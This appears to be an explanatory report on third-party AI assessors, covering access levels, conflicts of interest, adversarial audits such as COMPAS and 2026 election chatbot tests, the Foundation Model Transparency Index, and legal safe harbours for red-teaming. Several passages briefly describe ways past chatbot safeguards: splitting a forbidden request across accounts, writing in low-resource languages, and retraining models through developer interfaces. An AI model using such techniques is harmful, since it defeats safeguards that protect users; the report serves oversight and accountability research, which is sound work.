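# Third-party AI assessors: who they are, what they can do, and their conflicts of interest

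## What is a third-party AI assessor, and what does one do?

A third-party AI assessor is an organisation that examines an AI system, or the company that built it, and is neither the system's developer nor its customer. One assessor might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a controlled drug, while another might read a company's confidential risk report and say publicly whether its reasoning is sound. Users, insurers and regulators want this work because they have to rely on systems they cannot look inside. The developer knows its system best, but it also has the most to gain from a flattering account of it.

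Four kinds of organisation do most of the assessing. Civil-society groups and journalists test products already in use, usually without asking the company. Universities study AI systems as research and develop many of the methods other assessors use. Specialist non-profit evaluators, such as METR in California, test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often by agreement with the developer. Commercial firms, from security start-ups to long-established product-testing companies, sell assessments. Governments also run their own testing bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

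Assessors started by testing products that anyone could access. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which outsiders found bias in advertising, tenant-screening, hiring and criminal-justice software, and lawsuits, congressional hearings or product recalls followed. General-purpose language models gave developers a reason to allow earlier testing, because it may be too late to discover after launch that a model can help someone build a weapon. From about 2023, developers such as OpenAI let selected outsiders test models before release, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that access more than a few weeks before launch was still rare at the end of 2025. By then METR was also reviewing unpublished company documents, and in 2026 some assessors placed staff inside the companies, an arrangement called embedded evaluation.

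### First, second and third parties

The vocabulary comes from older kinds of inspection. In the convention Raji and colleagues describe, a company that checks its own product carries out a first-party audit. A buyer that checks a supplier, or hires someone to do so, carries out a second-party audit, such as a city testing facial-recognition software for bias before buying it. A third-party audit is the work of an ostensibly independent body. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a laboratory that tests a toy for heavy metals and belongs to neither the toy maker nor the buyer.

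AI researchers classify assessors in different ways. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Read literally, this includes another department of the same company. Raji and colleagues call oversight internal if the people checking have an employment or contractual tie to the company, and external if they have none. A consultancy that a developer hires can therefore be both "third-party" and "internal". Investigations by journalists and academics have exposed some of the worst failures, but by convention they do not count as audits. The term "assessor" is broader and includes the people who conduct them.

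### Evaluation, red teaming, audit, assurance, certification

People in the field often use these words interchangeably, which causes trouble, because they promise different things.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might give a model several hundred graduate-level science questions and score the answers automatically. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments and their testing bodies, separates capability evaluations like this one from propensity evaluations and uplift studies in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have, for example, only an internet search.

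In red teaming, the tester plays the attacker and looks for a way past the safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and sending them from several accounts.

An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. New York City's rules on hiring software, for example, specify what a bias audit must contain. Raji and colleagues point out that "Is there bias?" is too vague a question to audit, but an auditor can determine whether an advertising platform violates a named provision of the Fair Housing Act. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report, adds that there must also be criteria for the auditor. By this standard, much of what is called auditing at frontier AI companies is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing,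 as they define it, did not yet exist.

Assurance means giving others justified confidence in a system, and audits are one part of it. Kim and colleagues stress that assurance covers how a system is built as well as the results, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They tried their method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing the people involved and scoring the work against a table of good practice.

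ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or service meets specific requirements. A familiar example is the UL safety mark on electrical goods, which Brundage and colleagues say appears on 22 billion products a year.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists three reasons developers bring in outsiders: confirmation (rerunning or reviewing the developer's own tests), robustness (applying the assessor's own methods) and supplementation (adding expertise or extra staff). Supplementation is useful, but it is closer to contracting than to oversight. When a developer writes in a launch document only that "external experts" took part, readers can't tell which of these happened.

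### What there is to assess

The simplest thing an assessor can examine is a model, the trained network on its own. An assessor can also examine a deployed product, which is the model plus everything around it, including standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, memory, and tools such as web search. Other assessments cover a company's safety practices, such as who may approve a release and how well the company guards its model from theft. After an incident, an assessor may reconstruct what went wrong.

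A sound finding about one of these can mislead people about another. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. An auditor may examine the well-behaved flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company. The company may add a tool or relax a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of software that chains many steps together. Strong defenses on a public service offer little protection if a thief can copy the model from a poorly defended server and run it without the safeguards. They conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole. That seems right for questions of overall risk, but a hospital choosing a transcription tool needs an answer about the tool.

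Incidents are hard to investigate from outside because whoever ran the system holds the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access (2026)* classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. A developer examining its own model can in principle access everything, while an outside regulator or response team typically starts with inputs, outputs and visible behaviour and needs the developer's cooperation to get further.

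### Access limits what an assessor can claim

The same holds for assessment generally. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows three terms from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built and deployed the system. Interviews with staff belong in the same category as documents.

| Access | What the assessor gets | Kind of claim it can support | What it leaves open |
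|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, sees outputs | "The system did this", or "we did not find this in three weeks of trying" | Whether the ability is truly absent |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | A tighter estimate of how often a behaviour occurs | Most of the internal workings |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, the means to retrain the model | Whether a hidden ability surfaces under retraining or direct manipulation | How the company makes decisions, and what other models it has |
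| Documents and staff | Training records, internal test results, interviews | Whether the company followed its own release rules in the cases examined | Whatever the company withholds |

Black-box testing can prove that a system gives harmful answers, but it can't prove that it never will. Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 requests at random from ordinary use and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean about 3,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. This estimate doesn't cover attackers, who do not pick their requests at random. Refusal and inability also look alike from outside, so assessors ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse.

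*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, shows how the system really behaves, and carries less risk of exposing trade secrets or helping attackers than deeper access does. This conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because an assessor can show that a product fails from its outputs alone but needs more access to offer reassurance that it works.

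Access also includes time with the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days a tester can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or find out why one broke. Authors also define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count a view of the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues' glossary counts it as grey-box, so a reader can't tell from the label "grey-box" alone exactly what access an assessor had.

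Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels that differ in access, time and method. At level 1, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. This can catch glaring problems. Level 2 takes months and adds internal records, interviews and reruns of some of the company's own tests, which can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results but probably not a determined deception. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect deception. In January 2026, the group thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was infeasible. They estimate that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 costs $1 million or more, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

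### Five questions to ask of any assessment

*Outsider Oversight* is a major source of the idea that someone has to design the whole arrangement, beyond calling for "audits". Raji and colleagues argued against proposals that relied on audits the company itself commissions, runs and pays for. They compared thirteen American inspection schemes, from organic food labels to nursing homes, by scope, auditor independence, access, professional standards and what happens after the audit. The schemes differ widely, but all give the auditor some route to confidential information, which outside assessors of AI have struggled to get. They concluded that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces little follow-up.

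Five questions bring out most of what matters in an arrangement:

- Who chooses the assessor? In all six of the third-party schemes in the survey that use private auditors, the audited company does. Those schemes all require accreditation, which AI mostly lacks.
- Who pays? Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and so vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.
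- Who grants access? For unreleased models it is nearly always the developer, and an assessor that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms.
- Who controls publication? Brundage and colleagues found that confidential, one-off contracts usually settle this, and that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them.
- Who must act on the findings? If the answer is nobody, the company can read the report and carry on.

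A company can control much of its own audit. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report.

### Independence, competence and conflicts of interest

Independence is freedom from the assessed company's influence over the scope, methods, conclusions and publication of the work. Competence is the skill, equipment and time to find what is there. An assessor can have one without the other, so Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* asks professional bodies to produce ethical standards and competency frameworks as separate tasks. The US standards agency NIST sold no facial-recognition software, yet for years its regular tests of such software did not measure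 differences between demographic groups. An outside audit, Gender Shades, prompted NIST to measure them, and it found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people as much as 100 times as often as white men. A developer's own safety team has the reverse problem, because it knows the system well but answers to the people who want to release it. Gaining competence can also weaken independence, because an auditor who stays with one company for years learns how it works but also gets used to it.

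A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could sway an assessor's judgement, whether or not it does, so having one does not imply misconduct. The conflict is actual when the incentive exists, as when an evaluator's next contract depends on the company whose model it is judging. It is apparent when an outsider would reasonably suspect an incentive that does not exist, for example because a reviewer once worked for the company but has sold the shares and had no part in the system under review. Apparent conflicts still do damage, because an assessor's conclusions are of little use to people who do not believe them. Disclosure can clear up an apparent conflict but does not remove an actual one, though it lets readers allow for it.

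The literature on assessors also has conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for far more third-party auditing, and its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could expect more work if companies followed that advice. These affiliations, listed on the paper's first page, are a reason to check its argument carefully but not to reject it.

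## What can civil-society groups and journalists find out from outside?

When civil-society groups and newsrooms test an AI product, they usually carry out an adversarial audit, which is done without the company's consent or help. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to "audit studies", which US government economists developed to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical study, a black and a white tester with matching finances ask about the same flat, and the economist counts how often the agent treats them differently. An auditor can learn a good deal about an AI system without seeing inside it, just as the economist can detect unequal treatment without knowing what the agent was thinking.

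### How an adversarial audit works

The group starts with a suspected harm and a standard the product should meet, and then it needs data. "Does the chatbot give the right registration deadline?" is a good question because the group can check the answer on a state website.

An outside group can ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and compare the replies with an answer key. Because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, careful testers ask each one repeatedly. Sometimes the questions themselves determine the correct answer. For Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of political beliefs that matched the positions of Hungarian parties, and asked which party fitted best. The correct answer was the matching party, and the researchers concluded that neither system was reliable.

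A second method is to open a test account as a fictional user and record what the product does. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about subjects such as self-harm and drugs. Its researchers judged 53 per cent of 1,200 responses harmful. Testers can also change one detail of an account, such as the age, to see whether the product responds differently.

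Real users can also donate data by exporting their own history or installing a browser add-on that records what they see. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, used an add-on to collect Instagram feeds from about 1,500 volunteers. Donated data show what real people see, but people who volunteer are not typical users.

When a government uses the software, outside groups may be able to obtain scores, contracts or more through public-records law. Rotterdam's city government gave the newsroom Lighthouse Reports the model it had used to score welfare recipients for fraud risk, which is deeper access than most professional evaluators get to a commercial chatbot. Public-records law doesn't cover a private company's own files, though.

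Once it has the data, the group compares outcomes against the answer key or between groups of people, which is harder than it sounds.

### COMPAS and the choice of a fairness measure

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the newsroom's 2016 investigation into whether the program's errors fell equally on black and white defendants. The reporters picked Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws, and asked the sheriff's office for two years of scores. They received scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, matched them to the scores by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. In a random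 sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

COMPAS scores were about equally accurate for black and white defendants overall, but the errors went in opposite directions. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black people as medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48 per cent of white people as low risk, against 28 per cent of black people.

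Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, reanalysed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company used a different measure, predictive parity, which requires that people with high scores reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS did well by that measure, since 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended. ProPublica replied that it had reported this itself, and that the disparity was in the incorrect predictions.

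Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both measures when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Four quantities are tied together:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. In the Broward data, p was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

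A risk score's flags can be equally accurate for black and white defendants and still wrongly flag a larger share of the black defendants who do not reoffend. Suppose a score catches 60 per cent of reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Of 1,000 black defendants, 510 reoffend and the score catches 306 of them. It must then flag 510 people in all, so it wrongly flags 204 of the 490 who do not reoffend, or 42 per cent. Of 1,000 white defendants, 390 reoffend, and the same calculation gives 156 wrongly flagged out of the 610 who do not, or 26 per cent.

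So the dispute was largely about which error matters more. A judge reading a score wants to know what it predicts, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of a false alarm. This is a question of values, so more access to COMPAS would not have settled it. Both measures also rely on arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcomes everyone used to check the score are already biased.

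ProPublica published its data, which let others correct it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had applied their two-year cutoff correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This left too many reoffenders in the dataset, which inflated the reoffending rate but did not change the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the story.

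### Testing chatbots before the 2026 midterms

Ten years later, the product being tested is often a chatbot. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced interim results eight days before the vote.

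The researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording so that the test reflected how voters ask. The questions covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races. From September, they also asked four of the questions in Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

In an October sample, they found that 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics stated a fact that was inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Error rates varied widely between products. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product supplied about the same number of answers, the other four averaged roughly 7 per cent. In Spanish, 32 per cent of voting questions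 produced a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

NPR covered the test in its November story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

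Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A developer interface lets programmers send questions straight to a model, which can bypass what the company adds to the public chatbot, such as a link to an official site. Testers use these interfaces because a script can then send thousands of questions. In January 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through developer interfaces, and they acknowledged in their Las Vegas Sun article that these don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of those testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message.

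If the web results in 2026 were comparable, the interface explains little of Claude's poor performance. But "comparable" could mean 30 per cent or 20 per cent, and a reader would want both figures. The October announcement also left the full methodology for a final report after the election. Publishing early made sense as a warning to voters, but it gave the companies and other researchers less to check.

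Other tests from the same campaign make it harder to attribute the errors to one group's method. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. In 48 per cent of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The reporters traced many errors to websites that also appeared to be AI-written. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested only ChatGPT and Google's AI, and reported that the two directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

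These projects measured different things, so their numbers can't be averaged or ranked. But they agree that a voter in autumn 2026 needed to check a chatbot's answer against an official source.

### What outsiders know, and what they can't see

None of these groups needed a company's permission to ask questions or publish the answers. They also know which questions matter to people a developer may overlook. A general test of a chatbot's factual accuracy would probably not have shown that Spanish speakers in Nevada get fewer answers about voting. Matching Hungarian parties to beliefs requires someone who follows Hungarian politics.

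Outside groups choose their own questions, so the selection can be lopsided. The midterm test included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten close races, and the announcement mentions no equivalent set for Republicans. That doesn't affect the error rates for voting deadlines, but it is a reason to check each group's question list and donors before relying on its broader conclusions.

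Outsiders know least about how people use the product. An outside audit can estimate how often a chatbot gets a deadline wrong, but only the company can estimate how many voters ask about deadlines. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.51 per cent of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. Outsiders could not have produced that figure and cannot easily check it.

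Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on how people use AI. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's use. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups did their own analysis. Outsiders can answer more of their own questions this way than by reading a company report, but they depend on the company's goodwill and data collection.

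Outsiders also struggle to explain what they find. ProPublica showed that COMPAS made more false alarms about black defendants, but it couldn't explain why because it had the scores and not the formula. The Post could trace errors to bad websites because the chatbots cited those sites. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer with no citation, a tester can only guess whether the cause is old training data, a failed search or a missing safeguard.

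Money also limits the work. Collecting 150,000 short answers is now fairly cheap, but someone has to check them, and testing an AI agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than asking a chatbot about polling places. Grants often pay for a single project, so a group may test a chatbot before one election and be unable to repeat the test when the company replaces the model a few months later.

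### Lawsuits against watchdogs

Platforms can also make outside testing harder. Many forbid scraping, or automated data collection, in their terms of use, so an auditor who gathers posts with a script may be breaking a contract. AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project in 2021 after what it described as a threat from Facebook, Instagram's owner.

In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the Center had broken its terms by scraping posts and had gained improper access to a data service, and it sought compensation for lost advertising. It did not sue for defamation, which would have meant arguing about whether the reports were true. A federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the Center for its speech.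 X appealed.

In August 2024 a judge refused to dismiss another of X's lawsuits, this one against Media Matters, an American media watchdog. X had sued in Texas in November 2023, after Media Matters published screenshots of big brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X said Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, and had refreshed the feed until the pairings appeared. Media Matters had already laid off staff in the spring before the ruling, citing its legal battles.

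X had a point about the method, because an account like that can show that a pairing is possible but not how often ordinary users see one. Auditors can deal with this by describing exactly how they set up the account and claiming no more than it supports. Even with good methods, a small group could run out of money to pay its legal bills before it wins, which is why there have been calls for legal protection for good-faith research.

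### Data access under EU law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a legal route to some of this data. It obliges very large platforms and search engines to share data with "vetted researchers". According to Hartmann and colleagues, applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, need the data for a project on systemic risks, and publish their results free of charge. Approval covers only that project. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect.

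The same article gives nonprofits without a university affiliation a narrower right, covering only data already public on a platform. The Commission has shown some willingness to enforce this right, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 is less useful for studying chatbots because it applies only to services the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent, so it gives researchers no right to data from a high-risk hiring system, for example.

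### Should civil society have a formal role?

Under the AI Act, providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, and under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose the firms that audit them. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such audits mainly test compliance and limit the company's liability, whereas researchers and civil-society groups look for harm to the people affected. They therefore call for rules that give NGOs and investigative journalists access to platform data. They also want the AI Act to provide for third-party audits, with access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

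Rotterdam supports Hartmann and colleagues' case, since reporters there had the model itself and could examine how it treated immigrants. But the examples they cite are well-known successes, which show that outsiders can find serious harm but not how often they do. Access also won't supply the engineers, computing power or steady funding that many groups lack, and a right to inspect a large model is little use to an organisation that can't afford to run it.

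A formal role could also limit these groups' freedom. Companies will want confidentiality in return for deeper access, and a newsroom that agrees may learn more but be able to publish less. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies. If the test is too loose, a competitor's front group could get in, but a strict test could give officials a way to keep out critics.

Hartmann and colleagues' own classification of audits suggests a partial solution, in which basic access, including a "right to scrape", might need no accreditation. Only groups that want to see internal data or the model would need vetting. This could protect much of the work in this section with little risk to anyone's secrets.

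Even then, the company could ignore what they found. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must act on its hired auditor's recommendations within a month or explain why it hasn't, but it doesn't have to do either for findings from civil-society groups. Regulators could require companies to reply publicly to findings the regulators consider credible, and the groups would not have to sign anything to get a reply.

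## What can universities contribute, and what limits them?

University researchers also test AI products from outside, often with no more access than a newsroom has. Their main contribution is method. A good academic paper explains how to repeat the measurement, includes its data where possible, and is reviewed by referees who may catch mistakes before anyone relies on the result. Chouldechova's proof, which explained why ProPublica and Northpointe could both have their arithmetic right, was academic work. Academics also developed many of the attacks that *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists as evidence that outsiders find flaws developers miss. One group got past chatbots' safeguards by writing in languages with little training text, and others retrained models through the developer's own interface until the safeguards stopped working.

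### Gender Shades

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. The usual test photographs were mostly of light-skinned people, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned people and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and labelled each face by gender and skin type.

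Microsoft's program was right about 94 per cent of the time overall, but it misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The gap was wider for the other two programs. Face++, a Chinese product, misclassified 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women and IBM's program 34.7 per cent, while each misclassified less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

All three companies released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. They also tested two companies that the first study had left out, and found error rates for the same group of 31 per cent at Amazon and 23 per cent at Kairos. The comparison suggests that being named in public made a difference, although it wasn't a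 controlled experiment, and the companies could have tuned their programs to a test they now knew about. The retest was possible because the first study had produced a set of photographs and a procedure that researchers could reuse.

### Scoring the companies

A more recent academic project assesses the developers themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main general-purpose model. It is the third edition of the index, and the researchers work at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

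The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards. For example, a company gets one point for disclosing the energy used in the final training run and another for naming the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks.

The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. The companies could then respond, and their clarifications and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points.

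The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Nine companies appear in both editions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, slipped to 66, and these are the other eight:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
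| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |

The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the test got harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same and 55 were new, and the team scored several secretive companies for the first time. Reports written by the Index team also scored about half as much as those written by companies, partly because a company can disclose things that no outsider could have found. But some of the decline is real. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

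Replicating companies' safety tests is one of the main things academics can offer, but companies mostly withhold what it requires. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

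The Index gives a point for disclosing a risk evaluation whether the results are reassuring or alarming, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. A careful company that publishes little will score badly.

### Time, money and people

The 2025 Index took a year to produce. The team began drawing up indicators in January, selected each company's main model as of May, and published in December. For OpenAI that model was o3, although GPT-5 had come out in August. The delay matters little in a study of company practices, but a safety test of a particular model can be out of date before peer reviewers read it.

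AI can speed up part of the work. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for evidence. For each company, the agent found evidence the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators and missed evidence they had found on an average of eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so an expert had to check everything. Another reason to have a person check is that the agent ran on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the six companies.

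Academics gain less from repeating a test than from inventing one. Journals and conferences want new work, and running last year's test on this year's model rarely counts as new, even though a regulator or customer might find it more useful. The Index is unusual in having lasted three editions, but most of its questions changed during that time. The changes improved the test but made results harder to compare across editions.

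Researchers may need to train a model to find out why it behaves as it does, which costs far more than questioning a chatbot. IBM told the Index team that Granite 3 8B, a small model by current standards, cost about $10 million to build. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. So academics mostly study models that others built and can withdraw.

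Universities also lose people who know how to assess AI systems. According to Ahmed and colleagues, about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the Index, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. The team had finalised its scores by then, he took no further part, and a colleague reviewed his earlier work. That seems a reasonable way to handle the conflict of interest. University labs also have to keep training new testers, because their students graduate every few years.

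### Account bans and the proposed safe harbour

Safety researchers need to try to get around a model's safeguards, but most developers' terms of service forbid this. A company can respond by closing the researcher's account or, in principle, by suing, as X did to groups that monitored it. In the United States, it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks.

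Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during good-faith research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney suspended the most, and repeatedly banned an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers. Their evidence that company rules discourage research comes from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead anyway, so it doesn't show how common bans are or how many people never started. They warned that researchers might choose milder topics to avoid trouble. Meta's Llama was popular for this work because researchers could download it and test it on their own machines without risking an account suspension.

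The proposed remedy combines a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published disclosure rules. It treats their testing as authorised, waives any terms of service that would forbid it, and publicly confirms that it was authorised if someone else sues them. Under the technical safe harbour, the company also tries not to suspend researchers' accounts, lets them appeal suspensions, and restores access if it suspended them by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, and usually keep the details of the flaws confidential for 90 days.

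One objection is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. The legal half deals with this by judging conduct afterwards, so someone who used a flaw to cause harm would have no protection. The technical half is more difficult, because an automated filter has to block or allow the account during the test. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. They also insist that the company should not have "sole discretion" over what counts as good faith, since a company embarrassed by a finding is badly placed to judge. Even a generous promise from the company would leave some criminal liability in place, such as for generating sexual images of children, so governments would have to protect that kind of testing.

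Companies have adopted parts of this. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. In March 2024, Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and reserved the right to decide whether researchers had acted in good faith. In the 2025 Index, IBM earned every point for monitoring after release, including one for disclosing its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none of those points.

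In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and support them if third parties pursue them. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement names no company that had adopted the safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network, and Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it on when to publish vulnerabilities. Neither company commented. HackerOne's standard also leaves out much of the technical protection, which matters more to a researcher whose most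 likely punishment is a closed account.

### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that ordinary software security has rules about this, but that his own practice with AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online. If other companies have built the flawed model into their products, it isn't clear whether the researcher should warn them too.

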